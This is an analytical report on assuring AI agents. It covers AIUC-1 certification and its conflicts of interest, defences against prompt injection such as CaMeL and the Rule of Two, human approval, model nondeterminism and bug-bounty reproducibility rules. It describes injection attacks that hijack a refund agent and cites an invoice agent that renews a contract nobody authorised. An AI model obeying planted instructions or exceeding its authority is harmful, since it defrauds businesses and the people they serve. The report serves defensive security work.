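KPMG (2026) announced in August that it had earned a certificate for aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's staff by voice and collects their expertise. KPMG reported more than 900 technical tests, including ones for invented facts, unsafe content and prompt injection. Aisha Tahirkheli, a KPMG principal, told CFO Dive that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. She added that the certificate did not eliminate risk and that not every agent needed one.

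Other published figures are larger:

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG, on aIQ Capture | More than 900 | "Technical tests" |
| ai-era.pages.dev, on the software company UiPath | More than 2,000 | "Enterprise risk scenarios" |
| Limebear, on ElevenLabs | 5,835 | "Technical tests" in 14 risk categories |
| Mindgard, on the scheme in general | More than 5,000 | Adversarial scenarios, including variants of the same attack |
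| Sensiba, on the scheme in general | "Thousands" | Adversarial prompts |

These figures probably do not count the same thing. If a scenario is a general situation, such as a shopper demanding a refund after the deadline, a tester could write five messages for it and send each one ten times. That would be one scenario, five prompts or 50 tests. Mindgard explains that the figure of more than 5,000 describes coverage across categories of attack, not distinct techniques. A tester may type an injection directly, plant it in a tool's output or translate it into another language, so the same injection may appear several times.

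Even the two companies that both report "technical tests" are hard to compare. KPMG's 900 tests could be 900 different messages or 90 messages sent ten times each. ElevenLabs averaged about 417 tests per category but does not give the number for prompt injection. Its agents had more than six times as many tests as KPMG's, but that does not show which are harder to attack. ElevenLabs may have needed more tests because its customers build many kinds of voice agent on its platform, while KPMG was testing one internal interviewer.

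Tahirkheli's statement is more informative than any of the totals because it concerns results. It still does not make clear how many minor vulnerabilities the testers found, or whether KPMG or AIUC decided what counted as minor. A seller could answer most of these questions in two sentences, for example: "AIUC sent 300 different injection attacks ten times each. Twelve attempts led to an unauthorised refund request, and the payment software blocked nine of them." Judging how much confidence such numbers justify requires statistics, and a buyer cannot do it from a total alone.

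### Uptake in 2026

AIUC-1 spread quickly this year, at least among companies that sell AI to other companies. Schellman (2026) became the first accredited auditor on 3 February. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced in May that its agents had passed an audit by Schellman. By August, other holders included the coding companies Cursor and Lovable, the legal AI company Harvey, and Fin, according to KPMG. The latest is BlackLine, which sells software to finance departments and announced its certificate on 18 November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). These announcements do not give the total number of certified agents.

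In June, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) began letting companies with an AIUC-1 certificate add the trustmark to their entries in its STAR registry. This makes certified sellers easier to find, but the Alliance doesn't test the agents again. It is also one of the standard's technical contributors, so its support is not an independent endorsement. Some certified companies have also helped shape the standard. ElevenLabs, for example, contributed to the requirements for voice agents. This is common in standard-setting and brings in people who know the technology, but it gives the companies some influence over the tests they have to pass.

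AIUC's partnership with the AICPA may matter most. In October, Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reported that the two organisations call their joint certification the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) says it combines two existing assessments, SOC 2 and AIUC-1.

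The combination makes sense for the refund agent because SOC 2 covers ordinary weaknesses such as McHire's password, and AIUC-1 covers the agent's response to a hostile complaint. It could also spare accountants from learning how to attack an agent. They would still need to decide how far to rely on AIUC's tests. If the AICPA required them to examine AIUC's methods and repeat a sample of its tests, AIUC's work would get the outside scrutiny it now lacks.

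### The conflict of interest

The main objection to AIUC-1 is that the same company, AIUC, writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser describes these roles and cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that they create conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC needs certified companies as customers for its insurance, so a stricter test could result in one fewer certificate issued and one fewer policy sold.

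Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. The comparison applies to much of the audit business, since sellers also choose and pay their SOC 2 auditors and ISO certification bodies. But those schemes divide the work between more organisations, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certification body is not allowed to advise its own clients on AI management. AIUC helps a client close its gaps, then tests the agent and decides on the certificate.

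AIUC's founders reply that insuring the agents it certifies gives AIUC a reason to certify carefully, because claims resulting from a weak agent would hurt the company. One of them, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk", because insurers track what goes wrong and can insist on precautions. whyyoushouldjoin's promotional profile, *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, adds that safer agents get better terms and that riskier ones must be fixed before they can get cover. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* similarly proposes requiring developers of the most advanced models to carry liability insurance, so that insurers put their own capital behind their judgements of risk.

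This argument is strongest when the company that assesses the risk also pays the claims, and AIUC apparently doesn't pay them. Mindgard, citing media reports, says AIUC is not a licensed insurer. AIUC designs and prices the policies, while a partner insurer issues them and pays the claims. AIUC earns a commission, part of which may depend on how low the losses are. Mindgard sells security testing for AI, so it may benefit from doubts about AIUC's tests.

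As an invented example, suppose a policy costs £50,000 a year, and AIUC keeps £10,000 of that plus a £5,000 bonus if claims are low. An attacker then tricks the insured agent into paying out £400,000. The insurer pays the claim, and AIUC loses its bonus. AIUC would suffer much more if the insurer ended the partnership, which gives the insurer a lot of influence. That influence disciplines AIUC, but how much depends on how closely the insurer examines AIUC's tests, which outsiders cannot see.

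Insurance also covers only some of the harm. Certified companies do not have to buy a policy, and without one, AIUC risks only its reputation when their agents fail. Even with a policy, a shopper may never learn that the agent revealed their address to a stranger, and so never make a claim. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, suggests that executives ask who will insure an agent and what the insurer has excluded. The retailer could ask its seller the same questions. If the policy excluded losses from prompt injection, that would be a useful warning even if the agent were certified.

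The founders' reply therefore weakens the objection but does not remove it. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". It could reduce the problem by publishing its scoring rules and letting other firms run the tests. Zeltser considers the audit report useful evidence that somebody tested agent-specific controls. He advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. The scope is especially important to check because the standard does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides what to submit.

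### Singapore's public programme

Singapore's government has supported the testing of AI applications without selling insurance or issuing certificates. In 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired companies that used generative AI applications with specialist testing firms. Each pair worked out which risks mattered for its application and how to test for them. The organisers published the lessons and followed the pilot with a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

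The pilot tested whole applications, as AIUC-1 does. Participants found that ready-made test data seldom suited their applications, so the retailer should expect to write some of its own hostile complaints to test the refund agent. They also found that testing only the final output could miss problems inside the application. Testers should therefore check the amount that reached the payment tool as well as the reply to the shopper. Many participants used language models to grade results, which the organisers advised them to do with care. A grading model given only the reply might pass a polite refusal even though the refund had gone through.

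The programme avoids AIUC's conflict of interest because the organisers do not profit when an application passes. But buyers have no certificate to ask for and no pass mark for comparing sellers. A seller that took part has practised testing its application, but the retailer would still have to ask what the tests found.

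## Fourth view: enforce limits in ordinary software outside the model

An agent that resisted 2,000 hostile messages in testing may still obey the next one. The fourth view is that the retailer should expect this and treat the language model as untrusted, much as it treats a stranger's input to a web form. Ordinary software that the model cannot alter then controls which accounts the agent can use, how much it can spend, where data can flow and which payments need a person's approval. An assessor can examine that software without predicting what the model will do.

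This works well for the refund agent, because an engineer can write down in advance nearly everything it needs to do. It works less well for a general office assistant, because strict limits rule out many of its uses. In both cases, the software can block actions that exceed the limits, but it usually can't check whether a permitted action is right.

### Why a database can separate commands from data and a model cannot

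The fourth determinism assumption, the separation of instructions from data, holds for a database when it runs a parameterised query such as `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE order_number = ?`. The database fixes the operation, a search of one table for one order number, before it fills in the shopper's text. Whatever that text contains, the database only compares it with the order numbers in the table.

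A language model has no such stage. It computes the probability of the next token from all the tokens so far,

$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n),$$

and the system prompt, the returns policy and the shopper's complaint are all somewhere among $x_1$ to $x_n$. Any markers that a developer puts around the complaint are just more tokens in the same sequence.

David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into misusing its own. He expects no complete fix, and so advises designers to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to every tool the agent can use. If the retailer could not tolerate that access, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

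### Probabilistic and deterministic defences

Microsoft (2025) divides defences against prompt injection into two kinds. A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely to work but may miss some instances. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail, even if the system contains a language model. The guarantee covers only that attack, so a £100 limit in the payment software does not protect shoppers' addresses.

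Most familiar defences are probabilistic. The retailer can tell the model to ignore instructions in customers' mail, insert special characters throughout the mail to mark it as untrusted, or screen it with a classifier. A guardrail that is itself a model is also probabilistic. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, note that it forces the attacker to deceive two models instead of one, which makes an attack harder without ruling it out. Researchers have already bypassed more than a dozen probabilistic defences. Stricter filters also tend to block more genuine complaints.

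Microsoft's deterministic defences include document labels, which administrators can use to stop its Copilot assistant from summarising a file, and a block on a type of image link that an attacker could have used to extract a user's data. Microsoft also uses defences that are not deterministic, partly because nobody has found a deterministic way to detect an injection.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly distinguishes enforced controls from advisory checks. It recommends never relying on an advisory check alone to prevent an action that must not happen automatically. A guardrail may hold back a suspicious complaint, but it should not be the only control preventing an automatic £10,000 refund to a shopper.

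### CaMeL, step by step

A spending cap limits the damage after an attacker has taken control of the agent. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is meant to stop planted text from taking control in the first place. It works in four steps, which Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, set out clearly:

1. A planning model receives the task from a trusted person and writes a short program of tool calls. It never sees the untrusted data.
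2. A second, "quarantined" model reads the untrusted data. It has no tools and can only supply values that the program asks for.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It tags every value with its source and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call and the tags, and allows or denies it. Each policy is a short piece of ordinary code.

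CaMeL assumes that the person who sets the task is honest. The refund agent cannot assume this about a shopper, so the retailer's standing instruction has to serve as the task, and the shopper's mail counts as untrusted data. A simplified program could look like this:

```
mail  = read_mail(message_id)
claim = quarantined_model("Which order? What is wrong?", mail)
order = find_order(claim.order_number, customer = mail.account)
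if claim.fault == "damaged" and order.days_since_delivery <= 30:
    refund(order, amount = order.price, to = order.original_card)
else:
    pass_to_clerk(mail)
```

Suppose the complaint about the kettle contains a hidden instruction to refund the last ten orders to a new card. The quarantined model may follow it, but it can return only an order number and a type of fault. It cannot call the payment tool or add nine more refunds to the program. If it returns an order number from another customer's account, the lookup fails. The amount and the card come from the order database, and a policy can enforce this by denying any refund whose amount or destination came from the mail.

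The tags also help with leaks. When the interpreter combines two values $x$ and $y$ into a new value $z$, only people who may read both can read the result:

$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

If Ana and the clerks may read one order, and Ben and the clerks may read another, only the clerks may read a summary of both, so the software will not mail the summary to Ana. The software tracks where the text came from, so it does not need to recognise Ben's address in the summary, which no simple filter could do reliably.

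The guarantee is that untrusted data cannot change which tool calls the program contains or the conditions for running them. With correct tags and policies, untrusted data also cannot reach a protected part of a call, such as the card number. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists what this kind of guarantee assumes. The user, the planning model and the tools must be trustworthy, so the guarantee does not cover a malicious tool description. It also does not cover ordinary mistakes, such as a model misreading an honest complaint.

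The example program also has a gap that no policy can close without defeating the program's purpose, because the shopper's mail still determines whether it takes the refund branch. Kolluri and colleagues describe a strict policy that allows an important action only if untrusted data played no part in the decision. Under that policy, the refund agent could never issue a refund by itself, because every refund depends on a shopper's claim. The retailer has to let the claim influence the decision, even though the shopper may be lying.

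### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually measure how much these designs hinder an agent's work using AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office accounts, with attacks that testers can add. Kolluri and colleagues report that deterministic defences such as CaMeL reduce task completion on the benchmark by up to 30%.

CaMeL looks worse when teams with competing designs rerun the tests. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59, though a small share of attacks on it succeeded. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports 18 successes out of 48 for CaMeL on the banking tasks, and roughly twice that for its own design. CaMeL did about as well as that design when CaMeL's policies were off, so the policies, not the split between two models, seem to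 cause most of the loss on those tasks.

These figures need some caution because each team was presenting its own system, and SecureClaw's team had to adapt CaMeL's code. The results also depend heavily on how the tools are documented. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it, so it needs to know the format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that AgentDojo's default tool descriptions omit the format, and that CaMeL needs it to achieve reasonable results. Writing the missing documentation is a modest, one-off job, and the retailer would have to do it for only three tools.

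A more basic problem is that some tasks cannot be planned without first reading the data. If an employee tells an assistant to "do what's on the list in Maria's email", the email determines the steps, which CaMeL does not allow. The refund agent has a milder version of this problem when a shopper's message asks for a refund and also for a change to the delivery address on another order. A fixed program would handle the refund and either ignore the second request or pass it to a clerk.

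Several newer designs try to recover some of the lost usefulness. FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the planning model look at untrusted data when it has to, but then restricts what the agent may do. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes a system that plans in several rounds and performs about as well on AgentDojo as an agent with no protection. The paper also cites a finding that CaMeL completes none of the tasks in AgentDyn, another benchmark.

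Nikolaou and colleagues add a check on the program before it runs. Their software turns the program into a map of every path it could take and tests each path against written rules. Adapted to the refund agent, one of their rules would be

$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{refund} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{amount tainted} \lor \text{recipient tainted})\big)$$

where **AG** means "at every point on every path" and "tainted" means that the value came from an untrusted source. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path as a counterexample and the planning model tries again. The method may reject some safe programs because it simplifies loops. An assessor would probably accept that, since a passing result covers every path in the map and not just the ones that a tester happened to try.

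The guarantee is weaker for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents and kept up to 57% of the performance of the strongest models. The programs needed about 41 tool calls each, compared with about five on AgentDojo, because the planning model had to prepare for pop-ups and failed clicks it could not see. An attacker who controls part of the screen can still mislead the agent into following the wrong branch of the plan. Policies help little here because they can check the amount in a refund call, but the position of a click doesn't show what the click will do. A retailer with an old order system should therefore build a refund tool for the agent instead of having it work through the screen.

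### Simpler designs for agents with one job

Few retailers will build an interpreter that tags every value. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, some of which need much less work. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | In the refund agent | What a hostile message can still do |
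|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list and never sees the results | Picks "start a return", "track an order" or "ask a clerk" | Trigger an action on the list |
| Plan-then-execute: the model commits to its tool calls before reading untrusted data | Always looks up the order, then the policy, then pays | Change what goes into a call, such as the wording of a reply |
| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each item and gives a restricted answer | One model per message answers "damaged: yes or no" | Falsify the answer about itself |
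| Dual model: one model plans and another, without tools, reads | The model that can pay never sees the complaint | Falsify the values that the second model extracts |
| Code-then-execute: the model writes a full program first | The CaMeL program above | Falsify those values, or steer the program to another branch |
| Context minimisation: software deletes the customer's words before the model writes its answer | The reply draws on the refund record alone | Influence only the first step |

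One of the paper's ten case studies is a furniture retailer's chatbot that files returns and cancels orders, similar to the refund agent. The paper suggests checking each request against a list of things that honest customers ask for, then removing the customer's words before the model writes its reply. Customers would log in, so the chatbot could not access another person's order. However, the chatbot would refuse an honest request that its developers had not anticipated.

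The refund agent could go further and send only fixed sentences with gaps for the amount and the order number. These replies would be duller, but the agent could no longer invent a returns policy, as Air Canada's chatbot did. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can secure a general-purpose agent with current models, and recommend building agents for specific jobs. The AgentDojo results support this advice, because much of the lost usefulness comes from the variety of the tasks, and the refund agent has only a few tasks.

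Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler still. Until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it changes something or communicates with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as human approval. The refund agent has all three because it reads strangers' mail, uses the order database and sends money. It has to read mail to do its job, but it could draft refunds for a clerk to send instead of sending money itself. Alternatively, a lookup tool that returns only the sender's own order would reduce its access to private data. Whether that order still counts as "private data" is a matter of judgement, and Meta acknowledges that the details are difficult.

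David C passes on a rule that handles this case better, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While the refund agent handles a shopper's complaint, it should be able to do only what the shopper could do on a self-service returns page. A shopper who injected instructions could then gain only what the page already offered.

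### Refunds within the limit that nobody deserves

A customer who falsely claims that a kettle was broken can still get a refund from the agent, just as they could from a returns page. The £100 cap limits the loss on each refund and a daily cap limits the total, but neither cap verifies the claim.

OpenAI makes the same point with an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that a software subscription is about to lapse and renews it so it can continue its work. Every control allows the payment, since the supplier is approved and the price is within the limit, but the payment is still wrong because nobody authorised the agent to sign a contract.

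In an invented example, the refund agent pays 60 refunds a day, averaging £35, for a total of £2,100. The daily cap is £5,000. If 5% of the claims are false, the retailer loses £105 a day, or about £38,000 a year, without ever reaching the cap. Lowering the cap would not help much, because false claims look like honest ones and the cap would stop both. On a busy day, a few fraudsters could use up the lower cap by noon, and honest shoppers would have to wait.

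Ordinary software can also reduce these losses by requiring a photograph for claims above £20, limiting each account to two damage claims a year, or holding the money until the courier scans the returned parcel. The parcel rule is the most useful because it does not rely on the shopper's word alone. But the courier would also scan an empty box, and many retailers do not want a cracked kettle back. Some share of refunds will still go to people who lied, as it did when clerks made the decisions, and the retailer can only measure that share and decide how much to accept.

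### Human approval and its limits

When neither software nor a model can settle a question, the decision usually goes to a person. In Outlook, Microsoft's assistant drafts a message but the user has to send it. GitHub's coding assistant runs read-only tools by itself and asks before using the others. In its customer guidance, Microsoft calls this kind of check the last line of defence.

Approval is partly deterministic and partly probabilistic, because the payment software can require a clerk's approval but cannot make the clerk read the claim. Kolluri and colleagues call this danger "confirmation fatigue". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that non-experts often rely too much on a computer's suggestion. If the retailer gets 400 refund requests a day and a proper check takes two minutes, checking all of them would take more than 13 hours a day, and the agent would save little work. Checking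 only the 30 largest would take one hour.

Deterministic controls can help here by reducing the number of questions. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals that different designs needed on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's o3-mini model:

| Design | Approvals needed across completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every important action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Adds tags and policies, and asks only when a call breaks a policy | 32.4 | 35.5% |
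| FIDES, which also hides untrusted data from the planning model | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, their own design, which also tells the planning model about the policies | About 17 | 59.1% |

They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to deterministic defences, because researchers expected agents with these defences to work alone and compared them with unprotected agents that would need constant supervision in practice. This is a good argument for a company that would otherwise have a person approve every payment, but a weaker one for a company that would have let the agent run unsupervised.

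The experiment assumed that a person would catch every harmful call, so it did not test whether people approve the right ones. Asking fewer and better questions may therefore help more than the table shows, but a tired clerk may still approve a harmful call. Approval also does not recover all the lost usefulness. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), an agent with enforced limits still lost 8.6 percentage points on AgentDojo when the experimenters simulated a person's approvals.

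Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. This interrupts the user less often, but one careless approval then permits all ten actions.

If the model writes the summary that the clerk sees on the approval screen, an attacker who controls the model also controls the summary. The payment software should therefore fill in the amount, the card and the order history directly from the database, and show the shopper's words separately, marked as untrusted.

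### What an assessor can verify

Under auditors' rules, one test of an automated control is enough until somebody changes the control, and this applies to limits enforced in code. Questions that these limits don't settle need repeated measurement.

| Question about the refund agent | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can it pay more than £100 without a clerk? | Requests just below and above the limit | Yes or no |
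| Can it open another shopper's order? | Permission settings and a failed attempt | Yes or no |
| Can a complaint change the amount or the card? | The program and its policies | Yes or no |
| Does the model pick out the right order and fault? | A sample of real mail, with the correct answers | A rate |
| How many false claims does it pay? | Investigation of a random sample of refunds | A rate |
| Do clerks catch false claims? | False claims that the retailer adds to their queue | A rate |
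| How many honest requests does it refuse or pass to staff? | A trial on ordinary mail | A rate |

The assessor can answer the first two questions without tricking the model. If designers should assume that an attacker has direct access to the tools, a tester can act as that attacker and send requests straight to the payment tool with the agent's credentials. *Bounded Agents* includes a similar test, with 609 cases that treat the model as already compromised. If the payment tool rejects a £150 refund from the tester, it will also reject one from the model, however persuasive the shopper was. The result still holds if the model changes, as long as the tool and its permissions stay the same.

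This kind of test can miss a second route to the same money. The agent might be unable to pay £150 but able to issue a £150 gift card, or to change the order's price before refunding it. OpenAI recommends testing tools in combination as well as alone, and placing each limit as close as possible to the effect it controls. A cap inside the payment system covers every route that ends in a payment, not just the agent's refund tool. The assessor should therefore start from the bank account and list everything that can move money out of it.

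The assessor also needs to know who wrote the rules. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a design that checks each tool call before forwarding it, and compares it with a version of a system called Progent in which the language model itself generates the policies while the agent runs. Nikolaou and colleagues offer the option of having a model translate written policies into formulas. Ordinary software enforces a model's rule exactly, even when the rule is wrong. The assessor can read the rule about cards once if the retailer's engineers wrote it, but if a model writes a new one for every complaint, somebody also has to measure how often those rules are correct.

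## Can a test result be repeated, and does it survive changes to the system?

Test results for a language model don't last as long as results for a cap in the payment software, and the four views deal with this differently. Auditors who extend existing controls rely on change management. Certifiers of management systems check that the company has a procedure for changes. Testers repeat their attacks, at least every three months under AIUC-1. Engineers who put limits in ordinary software try to rely on as few test results for the model as possible.

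The evidence suggests that repeating a test result is the smaller problem. An assessor often can't reproduce a single run of the refund agent, but rates across many runs are steadier, and engineers can now make a model's output exactly reproducible with modest overhead. Changes to the system are harder to deal with because the company that hosts a model can alter it, or the servers it runs on, without the retailer noticing.

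### Why the same request can get different answers

Replies can vary even at temperature zero because the scores that the model gives to tokens can differ slightly between runs.

Computers store these scores with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of a sum can affect the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, 1,230 plus 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If the machine adds the two 4s first, the total rounds up:

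$$(1230 + 4) + 4 = 1230, \qquad 1230 + (4 + 4) = 1240$$

Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

The main cause of this variation is batching, in which a server saves time by processing several customers' requests together. The server may split a long sum differently for one request than for fifty, so the refund agent could get slightly different scores for the same complaint at noon, when the server is busier, than at midnight. A common explanation was that a graphics processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines showed that this is mostly wrong for language models, since the same multiplication gave exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row.

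These differences are tiny, and the same token usually still ranks highest. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a change in the last digit can swap them, and the model then continues from a different text. Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". In total, 80 of the complete answers were distinct. The team then switched to calculations that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

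*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of graphics processors, like batching, affect a model's answers. The effect is largest in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

### How much the answers and decisions vary

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), Atil, Aykent and colleagues ran five models ten times on each of eight sets of questions, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. Accuracy on the same questions varied by up to 15% between runs. Consistency depended heavily on the type of question. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs to 99.6% of navigation puzzles, but to only 50% of college maths questions. It never wrote identical text in all ten runs for a maths question.

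Those models are old, but newer commercial ones have varied too. *The Great Pretender* (2026) sent each prompt ten times to two Anthropic models at temperature zero. Haiku 4.5 gave identical answers 98.5% of the time, and Sonnet 4.6 only 58.5%.

A security team cares more about a model's decisions than about its wording. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models and had another model label each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Across 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, the label changed for 18–28% of requests, depending on the model. At temperature zero, it still changed for 5–12%. The changes were concentrated in borderline cases. Most requests for copyrighted text got inconsistent answers, while the models were very consistent about self-harm. A doubtful claim about a kettle is probably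 more like the requests for copyrighted text.

The figures at temperature zero are probably too high, because the labelling model also made mistakes. Kadadekar (2026) found a similar problem in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, which compared responses to the same requests under different batch conditions. Automatic scoring found that safety decisions changed in 0.51% of cases, but Kadadekar read 63 apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. In most of the others, the model had only worded its refusal differently. A larger comparison of 15 models found rates from zero to 2.39%.

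Kadadekar also reran 55 of the suspect cases. The decision changed in 22 of them with standard settings and in none with batch-invariant calculations. This is good evidence that batching caused those changes, although the three models in this part of the study were very small. All of these experiments concern refusals of harmful requests, so they are only a rough guide to how often an agent obeys instructions hidden in a complaint.

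Overall rates can stay steady even when individual results vary. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements in three runs. Its success rate was close to 96% each time, although the number of valid test cases differed between runs for ten requirements. An assessor who reruns a large set of attacks on an unchanged refund agent can therefore reasonably expect a similar failure rate, though different messages may succeed.

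### What reproducible output costs

Making output reproducible used to slow servers down a lot. One Thinking Machines job took 26 seconds with standard settings, 55 seconds with the company's reproducible version, and 42 seconds after some improvements. SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, later added a deterministic mode based on this work (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts that mode's overhead at about 34%.

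Other measurements showed larger slowdowns. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant calculations reduced the number of tokens a server could produce per second by up to 74%. In *LLM-42* (2026), a server handled eleven requests at once, only one of which needed reproducible output. That request forced the whole batch onto the slower calculations and cut the server's throughput by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why companies mostly reserve deterministic output for debugging and verification.

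Making results reproducible now slows a model much less than it used to. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed that many fast calculations already add numbers in a fixed order, and that results vary because the server chooses between these calculations according to the batch. Their system fixes only the few values that affect this choice. It took 1.04–1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, compared with 1.67–10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. They tested it on two open models, not on the largest commercial ones, but a provider can no longer easily argue that reproducibility is too slow to consider.

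An assessor should still ask for evidence that a "deterministic mode" works with the model being assessed. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the modes in SGLang and vLLM, another popular program, by changing the batch, how the server split up the prompt and how it used stored results. With a Llama model, most configurations gave identical scores every time. With a Gemma model, all four configurations gave different scores in every type of test. The effect on behaviour would be smaller, because different scores do not always lead to different words. The team's own system has a computer-checked proof, and its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons, but it is slower than the standard settings.

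The retailer can use these methods if it runs a downloaded model on its own servers. If it rents a hosted model, the provider has to offer them. The retailer might not want to pay for them on every complaint, but a provider could offer a reproducible mode for assessments and investigating incidents.

### Reproducible output on slightly different messages

Exact reproducibility would make failures much easier to investigate. If the agent wrongly refunded £90, an engineer could replay the same input and see the same decision, then check whether a new system prompt prevented the mistake. But the retailer still wouldn't know how the agent will treat a message that nobody has tried.

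Suppose the retailer tests a fully deterministic agent on 1,000 versions of a false claim, and the agent pays 20 of them. If the retailer repeats the test tomorrow, the agent will pay the same 20. Real shoppers will word their false claims differently, but if the 1,000 versions were typical, the agent will still pay about 2% of those claims. Determinism would also help a fraudster, because a message that worked once would work again whenever the rest of the input was the same.

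Small differences in the surrounding text can have large effects. *Safety in Batches?* (2026) studied prompts that contain several questions, not requests that a server groups together. It found that the same harmful intent could lead to opposite safety outcomes depending on which harmless questions came with it. Similarly, the refund agent might ignore a hidden instruction when it appears alone but follow it in a message that also asks about delivery times and the kettle's warranty.

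Qin and colleagues define a system as deterministic if the same prompt and the same starting state of the random sampler give identical results whatever else the server is doing. A system that always gives the same wrong answer meets this definition.

### How bug bounties treat faults that appear only sometimes

Companies that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, have had to decide how to handle faults that appear only some of the time. Staff usually start by trying to reproduce the fault. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes reproducibility as key to giving product teams a report they can act on.

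Some companies reject faults that they can't reproduce. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. More than a third had no channel for reporting weaknesses. Five, including Meta, excluded certain AI faults because they weren't reproducible. Meta's policy refers to faults that "cannot consistently be reproduced". But four of the nine companies most open to AI reports would consider an otherwise excluded fault if the researcher could reproduce it or demonstrate it convincingly.

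In March, OpenAI (2026) set a reproducibility threshold for its safety bounty. The bounty covers attacks in which third-party text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak information or take a harmful action, but the behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. A specific threshold is better than a vague demand for consistency because researchers know what they have to show.

The 50% threshold in OpenAI's bounty is far too high to serve as a measure of acceptable risk. An attack that works one time in ten does not qualify, yet an attacker who can send the message 22 times has about a 90% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. The threshold is reasonable for a bounty, which has to limit how many reports staff investigate, but a retailer that used it for its own launch tests would be making a serious mistake.

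Bounty programs also have to account for changes to the product. Microsoft pays for flaws in its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant only if they can be reproduced on the latest, fully patched version. In ordinary software, reproducing a flaw on that version shows that it hasn't been fixed yet. With a language model, an attack might stop working after an unrelated update and start working again after the next one. Microsoft also asks researchers for the conversation ID, which presumably lets its staff examine what happened even if they can't repeat the attack.

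0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty*, a programme backed by Mozilla, bases its payments partly on reproducibility. Making a standard model produce unsafe text earns $500, while an attack that works on models from several providers can earn $2,500. This pricing suits buyers fairly well, because an attack that works across providers is more likely to keep working after a change of model.

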